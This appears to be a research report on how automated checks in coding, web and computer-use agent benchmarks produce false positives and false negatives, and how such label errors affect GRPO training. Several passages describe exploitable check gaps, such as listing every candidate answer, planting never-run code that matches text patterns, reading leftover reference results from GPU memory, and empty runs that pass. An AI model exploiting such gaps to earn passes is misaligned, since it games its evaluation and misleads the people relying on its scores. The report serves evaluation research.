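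Studies also treat unclear cases differently. Wang and colleagues left undecided patches out of their count of errors. A test suite has no undecided category, so every patch that fails an added test counts as wrong. Inaccurate citations can further widen the spread of reported error rates. Li and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues as finding that 29.6% of passing patches are incorrect, but 29.6% is the share whose behaviour differs from the reference fix. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, describes the figure correctly.

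A weaker agent's passes also include more wrong ones, even with the same tests. The 26.1% and 31.1% figures come from fairly weak agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 80.5% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified. These studies also used different standards, so their figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the agents.

Some well-known percentages don't belong in the table because they are shares of tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that for 5,351 of 17,861 training tasks (30%), the tests accept a plausible wrong patch that someone could write from the issue alone. Similarly, Li and colleagues found a passing variant on 77% of tasks.

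The widest disagreement is over DeepSWE, where Yao and colleagues refute 43.5% of passing attempts and Rajan confirms errors in 0.9%. *Veritas* (2026) provides some evidence that the tests have gaps. It describes an experiment in which DeepSWE's reference solutions were tested with one block of changes removed at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still received full marks. The experiment doesn't show how often agents leave out such changes.

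The two audits flagged differences at similar rates, so their results seem to differ mainly because of which differences were counted as errors. Rajan's reviewers dismissed nearly all of the flagged differences. Even if all 47 patches that two models had classified as wrong were wrong, they would make up only 3.5% of the passes.

Yao and colleagues' procedure has the opposite bias, because it searches for any violated requirement and needs only one. When instructions are long, a high refutation rate is therefore likely even for careful agents. For example, if the tests leave 20 requirements unchecked and an agent has an independent 97% chance of meeting each one, it would violate at least one in 46% of its attempts.

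Reviewers could disagree about one of these violations. A DeepSWE task asks for a store of browser cookies and specifies that cookies marked "Secure" may be sent only over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol. An attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 also sends them over the encrypted version of another protocol, WebSocket. TestJack's cheaper variant refuted the attempt, which is correct by the letter of the instructions, but a reviewer who asked whether the cookies remain protected might call the difference harmless.

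The audits covered different attempts, and possibly different versions of the tests. Yao and colleagues used a copy of DeepSWE from June 2026 and warn that their counts depend on the version. Neither percentage is based on human judgments of the disputed patches. If people reviewed a common sample without knowing either verdict, they could determine how many of the differences are errors and how many of the instructions are too vague to judge a patch by.

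## How rule-based checks of web and computer tasks go wrong

Checks for web agents mostly compare text with a stored reference, so their accuracy depends on how well the rule writer anticipated the forms that right and wrong results can take.

### WebArena's five rules

WebArena builds its checks from five rules, used alone or in combination:

| Rule | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Exact match | The agent's answer is identical to the reference answer |
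| Required substring | The answer contains every required piece of text |
| Model-judged match | A language model decides that the answer means the same as the reference |
| Final address | The browser ends on the expected web address |
| Program check | Text that a program fetches from a page or a stored record satisfies a text rule |

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) corrected many errors in these checks while testing the web agent AGENTOCCAM, and list them in the paper *AGENTOCCAM*.

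Exact match rejects correct answers that contain extra words. The reference for task 254 is the phone number 4125785000, so an agent that answers "The phone number is 4125785000" fails. Exact match accepts a wrong answer when the reference is wrong. For task 363, only the wrong distance of 748m could pass until Yang and colleagues corrected the reference to 778m. An agent can also pass by guessing when the reference is short. In tasks 178 to 182, the agent has to find out whether an issue is closed, and the reference was only "Yes" or "No".

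A check that looks for a required substring allows extra words, but it can still reject a correct answer because of formatting. Task 97 required the text "914km" and so rejected "914 km". Read literally, the same rule accepts "1914km", "not 914km" and a list of ten distances that includes the right one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn developers about negations and about agents that list every possible answer. They estimate that faults in WebArena's text matching overstate agents' performance by 5.2%.

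When a model judges the match, the result depends on how its instructions are worded and how the program stores the reference answer. The reference for task 16 is a driving time of 2 minutes and a walking time of 16 minutes, stored as two items. The program had the model compare the whole answer with each item separately. The model found the answer only partly equivalent to each, which scores zero, so even the reference answer would have failed. Yang and colleagues joined the two items into one. They also told the model to accept additional information that does not contradict the reference. This helps fuller answers pass, but it also lets through false statements on points the reference doesn't cover.

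A model can also misapply a clear rule. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, grades all its tasks with one language model, whose instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%. *Veritas* reports an experiment on 500 of these tasks. The model accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40 tasks and rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100. It gave different verdicts on 72 tasks when it graded the same input twice.

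The final-address rule rejects an agent that reaches the right page at a different address. In task 261, the shop shows the same headphones at two addresses, one ending in "headphones.html" and the other in "electronics.html?cat=60", but the check accepted only the first. Used alone, the rule would accept an agent that ended on the right page and then told the user something false about it.

Program checks can be too strict or too lenient, just like the text rules they apply. In task 415, the last comment on a proposed code change had to be exactly "@davepgreene", so a full sentence that mentioned him failed. The check for the forum task about needing a car in New York looks for "a car in NYC" in a post on the right forum, so an advertisement for a car in NYC would pass.

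None of the rules for answers checks how the agent found its answer. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (Wei, Wu et al., 2026) reports an example from VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images. One task sends the agent from a forum to Wikipedia, but a model can answer it from memory. Agents passed it nine times without opening Wikipedia. Their answers were right, but the passes don't show that the agents can work across two websites, which the task was meant to test.

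### What a check of the final state leaves out

When a task changes something on a website, the site's state is better evidence of success than the agent's report, because an agent can say it cancelled a booking when it didn't. But a programmatic check usually covers only part of that state.

Wei and colleagues excluded one VisualWebArena task because an agent that does nothing passes its check. The agent has to change which forums a user subscribes to. The check confirms that three forums are missing from the user's list, which is already true at the start, but it doesn't test for the subscription that the task requires.

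Checks that cover more of the state can still miss a step. In τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a bank. Depending on the task, the check compares the final database with the reference, looks for particular actions, or searches the agent's messages for required information. *Veritas* describes a test of 146 of these tasks using altered reference solutions that should all have failed. Some left out one step, and others changed one value slightly. On 33 tasks, the check rejected an empty run but accepted at least one of these near misses. On those 33 tasks, it caught an average of only 53% of the near misses.

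Unwanted side effects are harder to catch because the developer has to anticipate damage unrelated to the task. If an agent is supposed to delete one review from a shop but deletes every review, a program that only checks whether the one review is gone will still pass the run. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers to also check parts of the state that the task should not affect.

Comparing the whole database with a reference copy would reveal the missing reviews, but it would also make false negatives more likely, because many tasks have more than one good outcome. If two flights suit a customer equally well and the reference contains only one, the check fails an agent that books the other. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the reference include every state a successful agent could reach, which is practical only when there are few such states.

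### State left by earlier runs

A check of the final state can credit an agent for work done in an earlier run. Wei and colleagues found this problem on VisualWebArena's forum site while comparing ways of showing web pages to agents. A setting that should reset the site between tasks has no effect, so subscriptions from one task are still present in the next, and nine tasks are graded by reading the list of subscriptions.

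The audit treated a success on these tasks as unearned if the agent had never visited the forum the task required, which was true of six of the 37 successes. Three of the six came from Gemma-3-4B, a small model, which had only eight successes on the whole site when it read pages as text. Without those three, the text set-up's lead over a set-up with annotated screenshots fell from 2.96 to 1.48 percentage points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

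Six errors among thousands of runs hardly affect an average score, but they can decide a comparison between weak agents, which have few successes. The errors also depend on the order of the tasks, so the same agent could fail a task when it comes first and pass it when it comes later.

On WebArena, the same audit found no unearned successes among 37, but its test misses some cases. In task 597, an agent opened a forum that an earlier run had already joined, saw a button labelled "Unsubscribe", and finished without doing anything. This was sensible because the subscription already existed, but the pass is no evidence that the agent can subscribe to a forum.

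Leftover material can contain the answer. KernelBench, a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, did not clear its reference results from the processor's memory. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis showing that an agent's program could read them there.

Restoring the site before every task removes state left over from earlier tasks, but it takes time. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) reports that leftover state made WebArena results hard to reproduce and large-scale parallel runs impractical.

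### Tasks in which nothing should change

Some tasks test whether an agent refuses a request. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, a customer may ask to change a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the rule and refuse, which leaves the database as it was. An agent that never responds leaves the database in the same state, so a check of the database alone can't distinguish it from an agent that refused correctly.

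Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The two agents may have passed different tasks. GPT-4o may have solved tasks that require a change and failed some that require none by making a change it should have refused.

The do-nothing agent's score measures the false-positive rate directly, which is rarely possible. If an empty response is never a proper answer to a customer, the agent's true success rate *p* is zero, and the formula for the score reduces to the false-positive rate *a*. The check therefore wrongly accepts 38% of empty responses. It may accept a very different share of other wrong work, such as bookings on the wrong date.

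SWE-bench's admission rule would exclude these tasks, because the untouched database already passes the check. But without them, the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent can refuse. A better check would require evidence that the agent handled the request, for example by looking up the ticket and explaining the rule to the customer.

τ²-bench can make such requirements but often doesn't. According to *Veritas*, the reference solution changes nothing in the database on 24 of the 146 tasks examined, all of them for the airline. None of these tasks scores the actions an agent should take, and 23 of them don't require any particular information in its messages. On those 23 tasks, an empty run still receives full marks.

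The opposite error is to label a task impossible when an agent can do it. OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a Linux desktop, includes a request to switch Chrome's interface to Korean. Human reviewers had labelled it infeasible because Chrome offered no visible language selector. The Surfer 2 agent used terminal commands to restart Chrome in Korean. Andreux and colleagues did not count this as a success, since the expected response was to report failure. If the user only cared about the language, that decision was a false negative.

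### When a competitor corrects the scoring

Developers found most of WebArena's known errors because they wanted a fair score for their own agents. Yang and colleagues, who built AgentOccam at Amazon and the University of Illinois, listed edits to 82 of the 812 tasks. Some edits correct typing errors or references, but many make a rule more lenient by replacing exact matches with required substrings, accepting additional addresses or splitting long phrases into shorter ones.

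As with relaxed repository tests, these changes can cause checks to accept wrong work. In tasks 308 to 312, the reference is the name of a person or an account. The edited check only requires that name to appear, so an answer that lists several candidates now passes if the correct one is among them. In task 528, a customer has to request a refund for a product that broke. The original check required the phrase "it broke after three days of use", so it rejected other wordings. The edited check requires "broke" and "three days of use" separately. A message saying that the product had *not* broken after three days of use would pass, because "broken" contains "broke".

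To keep the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues left unchanged a group of tasks that ask for an email to a shop owner, although the check fails any agent that sends the email instead of leaving it as a draft. They also reran two earlier agents with the edited checks. AgentOccam scored 43.1%, and SteP, the better of the two earlier agents, scored 33.3%.

It is less clear whether the comparison with WebPilot, another competitor, is fair. WebPilot's developers had not released their code, so Yang and colleagues used its published score of 37.2%, which didn't come from the edited checks. They state that AgentOccam also wins under the original checks, meaning that it still wins if every task with an edited check counts as a failure. That is a demanding standard for AgentOccam if its competitors keep their passes on those tasks.

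Andreux and colleagues at the agent developer H Company changed the scoring further by correcting 71 tasks and replacing the text rules with five language-model judges that decide by majority vote. In task 50, for example, they changed the reference answer from 24 orders to 21. Surfer 2 scored 69.6% with both changes and 67.4% with the judges alone, so the corrections account for 2.2 points.

The effect of the judges is unknown because Andreux and colleagues give no score under the original text rules. They argue that the judges both reject wrong answers that contain the required text and accept correct answers that differ from the reference. WebArena has 176 tasks with a required substring and only 45 with an exact match, so the judges could in principle have lowered the score. But Andreux and colleagues also put the error rate of evaluation by language models at 5–10%. A difference in score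 between Surfer 2 and an agent graded by the original rules could therefore come from the agents, the checks, or both.

This conflict of interest can skew a check even when developers act in good faith, because they have a strong reason to investigate failures that look unfair and little reason to investigate passes. Their corrections may all be right, but they will mostly remove false negatives and will raise the developers' own scores. OpenAI's human screening of SWE-bench had a similar bias.

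When research groups correct WebArena separately, they also create different versions of the benchmark. In task 293, the agent must give the command for copying a project. The original check required the exact command, Yang and colleagues allowed extra words around it, and Andreux and colleagues allowed a different domain in the address. An answer can pass one version and fail another, but scores from all three are reported as WebArena results. Developers can reduce the problem by rerunning competing agents under the same rules and publishing scores with and without their edits. A shared set of corrections would help more, and WebArena Verified, a later task-by-task audit, is an attempt to provide one.

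### Testing the evaluators themselves

Checks for computer tasks are often longer programs, each written for a single task. Agents' Last Exam uses such programs to check tasks that include data processing, statistics and scientific computing. *Veritas* reports an audit of 82 of these tasks, whose evaluators total about 43,000 lines of code.

A language-model agent read each evaluator and looked for cases where the evaluator would wrongly pass or fail a piece of work. It reported 723 suspected defects. A second agent tried to refute each one and discarded it if there was any doubt, which left 158. For 70 of these, the researchers could build a piece of work that should expose the defect, and they ran the real evaluator on it. These runs confirmed 36 defects and refuted 2. One run failed, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' set-up.

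The 36 confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks (33%), causing the evaluator to accept incorrect work or reject correct work. The total rises to 62 tasks if it includes defects that survived the second agent's review but that no run confirmed. The lower figure is more reliable, though it probably misses some defects because many runs were inconclusive. Neither figure measures how often real agents receive a wrong verdict, because the researchers built the test cases to exploit known weaknesses.

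Of the 158 surviving defects, 91 made an evaluator too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Another 19 were missing checks, and the rest caused crashes or inconsistent results. One overly strict evaluator gave a score of zero to standard commands for SLURM, which schedules jobs on computer clusters.

One of the lenient evaluators grades an analysis of gene expression, in which the agent must identify the genes that are more or less active in one group of samples than in another. A good answer includes the genes that truly differ and leaves out the others. The second requirement is usually measured by precision, the share of reported genes that are correct. If 100 genes truly differ and an agent reports 1,000 genes, including all 100, its precision is 10%. But the evaluator calculates precision only over the true genes, so it ignores the 900 false discoveries. An agent could report every gene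 in the data without penalty for the false ones. A check for a required substring has the same weakness, since an answer that lists every possibility will pass.

Another evaluator checks five totals from a set of processed transactions but not which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". A third evaluator grades a statistical analysis of survival times by searching the agent's program for five text patterns, without running it. One line of code that never executes can contain all five patterns, and the evaluator accepts survival times that are random numbers.

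Besides the gaps in τ²-bench, MCP-Atlas and DeepSWE, the researchers found that damaged results passed the checks on 6 of 33 usable tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3 of 39 in Terminal-Bench-Science.

*Veritas* also tests whether language models can write better evaluators, using tasks whose official verdicts had held up under such checks. The models saw the task but not the reference solution. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas system's evaluators rejected 97% of empty runs and 89% of incomplete or damaged results. But they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so they were less lenient than the official checks but had a high rate of false negatives.

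## How often web checks disagree with human reviewers

People have to judge real agents' runs themselves to find out how often the rules give the wrong verdict, because a list of faulty rules doesn't show this. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts judge 1,302 runs, including runs that the rules had passed, and published the labels as *AgentRewardBench*.

### Expert labels for passes and failures

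The runs come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Meta's Llama 3.3. They cover 351 tasks from five benchmarks, including WebArena and VisualWebArena. WorkArena and its harder successor WorkArena++ run on ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage orders, records and support requests. AssistantBench consists of questions that an agent has to answer by searching the live web.

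An expert answered three questions about each run: whether the agent completed the task, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. When two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

Lù and colleagues mainly wanted to test language models as judges, but they also compared the benchmarks' own rules with the expert labels. On the 1,106 runs set aside for testing, the rules had a precision of 83.8%, so the wrong share of passes, those the experts judged to be failures, is 16.2%. The rules had a recall of 55.9%, so the false-negative rate *b*, the share of successful runs they rejected, is 44.1%. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

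| Benchmark | Runs the rules accepted | Of these, wrong | Runs the experts judged correct | Of these, rejected by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 81 | 17 (21.0%) | 119 | 55 (46.2%) |
| VisualWebArena | 54 | 8 (14.8%) | 79 | 33 (41.8%) |
| WorkArena | 34 | 0 | 37 | 3 (8.1%) |
| WorkArena++ | 24 | 4 (16.7%) | 52 | 32 (61.5%) |
| AssistantBench | 4 | 3 (75.0%) | 8 | 7 (87.5%) |
| All five | 197 | 32 (16.2%) | 295 | 130 (44.1%) |

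These rules mostly err by rejecting correct work. They rejected 130 correct runs and accepted 32 wrong ones, about four false negatives for each false positive. The experts labelled failures as well as passes, so their data also give the false-positive rate *a*, which most studies of code can't estimate. The rules accepted 32 of 811 wrong runs, or 3.9%. On WebArena they accepted 17 of 191, or 8.9%.

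The agents failed so often that even a rate of 3.9% made about one pass in six wrong, and about one in five on WebArena. This is within the range that studies of coding agents report.

If two experts disagree about one run in ten, some of the 32 apparent false positives may be successes that an expert misjudged, and the experts may also have missed other false positives. The AssistantBench figures mean little, because the rules accepted only four of its runs.

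### Scores that are too low, by different amounts

Across all five benchmarks, the agents succeeded in 26.7% of runs according to the experts and 17.8% according to the rules. With these values of *a* and *b*, the break-even rate is about 8%, or 16% on WebArena alone, so the rules understate the success of all but very weak agents.

They don't understate it equally. On WebArena, the success rates were:

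| Model | Experts | Rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 24.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 16.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 4.0 points |

GPT-4o scored nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL under expert review but four points lower under the rules. A ranking is reliable if *a* and *b* are the same for every agent, but here they differed. Each model attempted 78 tasks, so the gap is seven tasks under expert review and three under the rules. A different set of tasks might change the order, but both sets of scores come from the same runs, so chance in the agents' behaviour can't explain why they disagree.

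The 46.2% false-negative rate on WebArena can't apply to every agent either. If the rules always rejected that much correct work, even a perfect agent would score only 54%. But *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) lists OpAgent with a reported score of 71.6%. OpAgent had instructions written for each website, and other developers clarify the expected answer format in the prompt. Such help can reduce false negatives without making the agent better at the task itself. Corrected checks may also explain some of the difference.

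### Two audits of failed runs

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 published runs that had been marked as failures, 93 from *AgentRewardBench* and 57 from OSWorld's desktop tasks.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, judged every run from its screenshots, actions and recorded reasoning. Two groups of people then judged 104 runs without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the reason for a failure. For the other 46 runs, Dong and colleagues accepted the models' shared verdict.

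They found that 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong. The agent had actually succeeded in 10.7% of the runs marked as failures, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. For example, some AssistantBench agents ran into CAPTCHAs or search engines that didn't work, and one OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

| Benchmark | Failed runs examined | Correct work rejected | Broken task |
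|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one of the five WebArena cases, the agent correctly listed which of the ten most popular posts in a books forum recommend a single book, but the check rejected its answer.

The 21.7% for WebArena is the share of *fail verdicts* that were wrong, so it isn't an estimate of *b*. The comparable figure from the expert labels in *AgentRewardBench* is 24% (55 of the 229 WebArena runs that the rules rejected were correct). Because both figures come from the same collection of runs, their close agreement supports the labels but doesn't show that the rate holds for other agents.

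WorkArena's rules look up records and fields in ServiceNow instead of matching text, which may explain why Dong and colleagues found no errors there. But a 10% error rate could go unnoticed in a sample of 24, and the experts in Lù and colleagues' study found correct runs that these rules had rejected.

The overall 15.3% also depends on who judged the runs. On the 104 runs that all four judges reviewed, the share of the checks' verdicts they called wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. These runs were harder than average because they included every disagreement between the models. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

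The audit sampled only failed runs, so it can't reveal false positives. Dong and colleagues say an audit of passes has yet to be done.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) also reviewed only failures. WebArena-Lite comes from *VisualAgentBench* (2024), which selected 165 WebArena tasks and corrected 39 of them, so some known faults in the checks had been fixed before this audit. One correction changed the expected answer for the customer with the fifth most orders from "Jane Doe" to "Matt Baker". Others replaced exact matches with a required substring or a comparison by a language model.

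Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four set-ups. The agent always kept a structured memory of its progress. Two set-ups also gave it written guides to the websites, and each set-up limited it to either 15 or 25 actions. People reviewed every run marked as a failure and changed the verdict only if the recorded evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements.

| Set-up | Actions allowed | Success by the rules | Success after review |
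|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| Memory and guides | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| Memory | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| Memory and guides | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

In two further set-ups, a small Qwen model scored 18.8% with the memory and 13.9% without it, but nobody reviewed those runs.

The rules rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successes in the corrected count, depending on the set-up. These errors could mislead a developer choosing between set-ups. For example, allowing more actions without guides seemed to lower the score by six tasks under the rules, but the difference was one task after review.

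People did not review the 192 runs that the rules had accepted, so the corrections could only raise the scores. If 21% of those passes were wrong, as in the WebArena part of *AgentRewardBench*, there would be about 40 false positives, nearly as many as the 47 false negatives that the review corrected. The average success rate would then be about 30%, close to the original 29% and well below the corrected 36%. The actual share of wrong passes may be lower, because GPT-5.5 is a newer model and the tasks had been partly repaired. But replacing exact matches with substring matches makes it easier for wrong answers to pass. Gan and colleagues note that in at least one task, state left by the previous run may have affected the result, and they kept that task in their counts.

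Oyamada and colleagues tested cotomi Act, an agent developed by NEC, on the 179 WebArena tasks with an available human success rate. Three annotators checked every automatic verdict because the rules had produced both false positives and false negatives on "a non-trivial fraction of tasks". After the review, the agent's success rate was 80.4%, compared with the 78.2% reported for people. They don't give the number of errors of either kind or the score before correction, so readers can't tell whether the review raised or lowered the score.

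### Rebuilding WebArena's checks

Correcting verdicts by hand helps only the runs that someone has reviewed. *WebArena Verified* (2025), by El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, instead audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired checks that did not match what the task required.

Their first major change is to the form of the answer. Instead of writing a free sentence, the agent fills in a fixed set of fields. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, written for users of the benchmark, describes the main ones:

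- the type of work: finding information, changing something or navigating to a page;
- the outcome: success, or a specific reason for failure, such as missing permission;
- the information found, as a list of items.

One task tells the agent to give each airport's name, state and postal code in separate fields. The check can then compare each value with the reference value instead of searching a sentence for required text. It also accounts for each value's type and converts different notations to a common form. This kind of comparison could treat "914km" and "914 km" as the same distance without accepting "1914km".

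The second change is that when a task alters a website, the check verifies the state stored on the server. According to *WebArena-Verified*'s download page on PyPI, the checks also examine recorded network traffic. This traffic can show whether the browser sent a request to make the change.

Both changes could reduce false positives as well as false negatives. In ServiceNow's example, an agent runs out of steps while it happens to be on the right page. The old check of the final address would pass this agent. The new rules also require the agent to report the type of work and a successful outcome, which it can't do if it never finishes.

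With the fixed format, an agent can still guess when a question has only two possible answers. The format also adds a new way to fail, since an agent that completes a task but reports the wrong type of work may be marked wrong. ServiceNow argues that current models rarely have trouble producing valid structured output, but valid output can still contain the wrong label.

El hattami and colleagues report that the new checks reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one baseline agent they evaluated. Their abstract gives no figure for false positives, and ServiceNow's documentation lists fewer false positives as a benefit but gives no measurement. The design gives good reason to expect a reduction, but its size is unknown.

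### One set of runs, two definitions of success

Better text matching can't settle what should count as success when the record of a run is incomplete. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied how much the definition of success matters by keeping the runs fixed and changing only the question put to a language-model judge. The runs were by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL on the 300 test tasks of *AgentRewardBench* that both had attempted.

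One question asked the judge to predict whether the agent had succeeded, and to choose the more likely outcome if the record was inconclusive. The other asked whether the record supported the conclusion that the agent had completed the task. A run with too little evidence could pass only under the first question.

With a model called Astra as judge and a screenshot of the final page, the results were:

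| Question to the judge | Claude | Qwen | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent probably succeed? | 26.7% | 18.3% | 8.3 points |
| Does the record support success? | 14.5% | 13.2% | 1.3 points |

The stricter question removed most of Claude's lead, although neither agent had done anything differently. Results from a third version of the question, which let the judge call a run unresolved, help explain why. Astra found supported success in similar shares of runs, 14.3% for Claude and 13.0% for Qwen. But it called 23.2% of Claude's runs unresolved, compared with 12.7% of Qwen's, so requiring evidence lowered Claude's success rate more.

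This was the largest effect in the experiment. Claude's lead also shrank by 1.2 to 3.7 points in the other four combinations of judge and screenshots, but two of those changes could be due to chance.

In one VisualWebArena task, the agent has to choose the product in the second row and second column of a page. Claude clicked the right product and Qwen clicked one in the first row. The record did not show the products' positions, so Astra accepted both runs under the lenient question and neither under the strict one. When Wang, Xue and colleagues added the positions to the record, Astra accepted only Claude's run under each question. The missing positions had caused a false positive under the lenient question and a false negative under the strict one.

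The experiment changed a model judge's instructions, not the benchmarks' own rules. But Wang, Xue and colleagues also used the two sets of labels in *AgentRewardBench* to calculate Claude's lead on the same 300 tasks. Claude led by 10.7 points according to the human experts and by 0.7 points according to the benchmarks' rules.

More accurate scores don't necessarily solve this problem. In one case, Wang, Xue and colleagues used known error rates from other tasks to correct each agent's score separately, aiming to match the benchmarks' own verdicts. Before correction, the judge's scores were 6.5 points too low for Qwen and 5.8 points too low for Claude, so the gap between them was off by only 0.7 points. After correction, Qwen's score was 1.5 points too low and Claude's was 5.4 points too high. Both scores were more accurate, but the gap was now off by 6.9 points.

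A recommended way to compare two agents is to estimate one's lead over the other directly. Researchers draw a random sample of tasks, have people label both agents' runs on each task, and use a model's verdicts on the full set to correct for an unrepresentative sample. With 50 labelled tasks, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated lead by 17% to 37%, compared with using the human labels alone.

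### False positives that remain uncounted

The best estimate for WebArena's original rules is still from *AgentRewardBench*, where 17 of 81 passes were wrong. Sampling error alone allows a true share from about 14% to 31%, and the range should be wider because several runs share a task. All four models are well behind current ones. A more capable agent should have a smaller share of wrong passes under the same rules, but none of these audits provides a count for such an agent.

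The expert labels may also miss some damage. Lù and colleagues asked about side effects separately from success, so an agent could complete the task, cause harm and still count as successful. If a user would reject work because of an unwanted change elsewhere on the site, the share of unacceptable passes could be higher than 16.2%.

Someone would have to review the runs accepted by the old checks and those accepted by the new ones to find out how many false positives WebArena Verified removed and whether it introduced any. NEC's annotators have already made some of these judgments for a strong agent on 179 tasks. Publishing their verdicts next to the automatic ones would provide the first count of false positives under the original rules.

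## Random and repeatable label errors in reinforcement learning

Developers use success checks to train agents as well as to score them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the check passes or fails the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the passing ones more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The harm from a wrong result depends heavily on whether the check repeats the error every time it grades the same work.

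### How GRPO learns from verdicts

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model makes several attempts at the same task, often eight, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The training program then makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58.

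If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns from a task only when at least one attempt passes and at least one fails.

This limits which errors can affect training. Tests that reject every reasonable patch waste computing time, but like tests that accept everything, they don't push the model in any direction. A single false positive in an otherwise failed group has a strong effect. If all eight patches are wrong and the tests accept one, that patch gets an advantage of 2.65, which is higher than the advantage of either passing patch in the example above.

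### Random errors

Suppose a check accepts any wrong attempt with probability *a* and rejects any correct one with probability *b*, whatever the attempt contains. Correct attempts then earn an average reward of 1 − *b* and wrong ones earn *a*. The difference is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

This is also the factor by which errors shrink the gaps between agents' scores. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with such verdicts. In their mathematical model, *w* is the share of attempts that are wrong, and it changes at the rate

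−η · (*J*/σ) · *w*²(1 − *w*)²

Here η sets the size of each training step and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the model gets some attempts right and some wrong, everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction:

- if *J* is positive, wrong attempts die out;
- if *J* is zero, the model doesn't improve;
- if *J* is negative, wrong attempts take over.

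When *J* is positive, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, though the delay can be long. Late in training, if the check never rejects correct work, the share of wrong attempts *w* falls in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is the number of training steps. If the check sometimes rejects correct work, *w* falls only in proportion to 1/*t*. To cut *w* to a tenth of its value, training has to run about three times as long without false negatives and ten times as long with them.

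Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted verdicts. The model's accuracy on new tasks rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so slower learning also meant a lower final score. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, the model scored 20.8 with correct verdicts. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

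Even web checks would be usable for training if their errors were random. Lù and colleagues measured rates of 3.9% for *a* and 44.1% for *b*, which give a *J* of 0.52.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error a model tolerates in practice. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three tests each, and evaluated it on 90 others using the true test results. In their main experiment, each group of attempts at a problem had a fixed probability of having all its test results inverted, with a new random draw each time the problem came up in training.

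Later studies usually cite the result for 15% noise. At its best, the model trained with that much noise solved 81.6% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 81.4% without noise. Late in training, the average score stayed within 1 point of the noise-free runs at up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are uncertain because each setting had only a few runs, and the true drop at 20% noise could be as much as 2.9 points.

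Inverting a whole group is a fairly mild kind of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group, so with 15% noise the training signal is correct for 85% of groups and exactly reversed for 15%. On average, 70% of the signal remains. When Plesner and colleagues instead applied 10% noise to single attempts or single test results, the best scores fell by 3 to 5 points, though most of these settings had only one or two runs.

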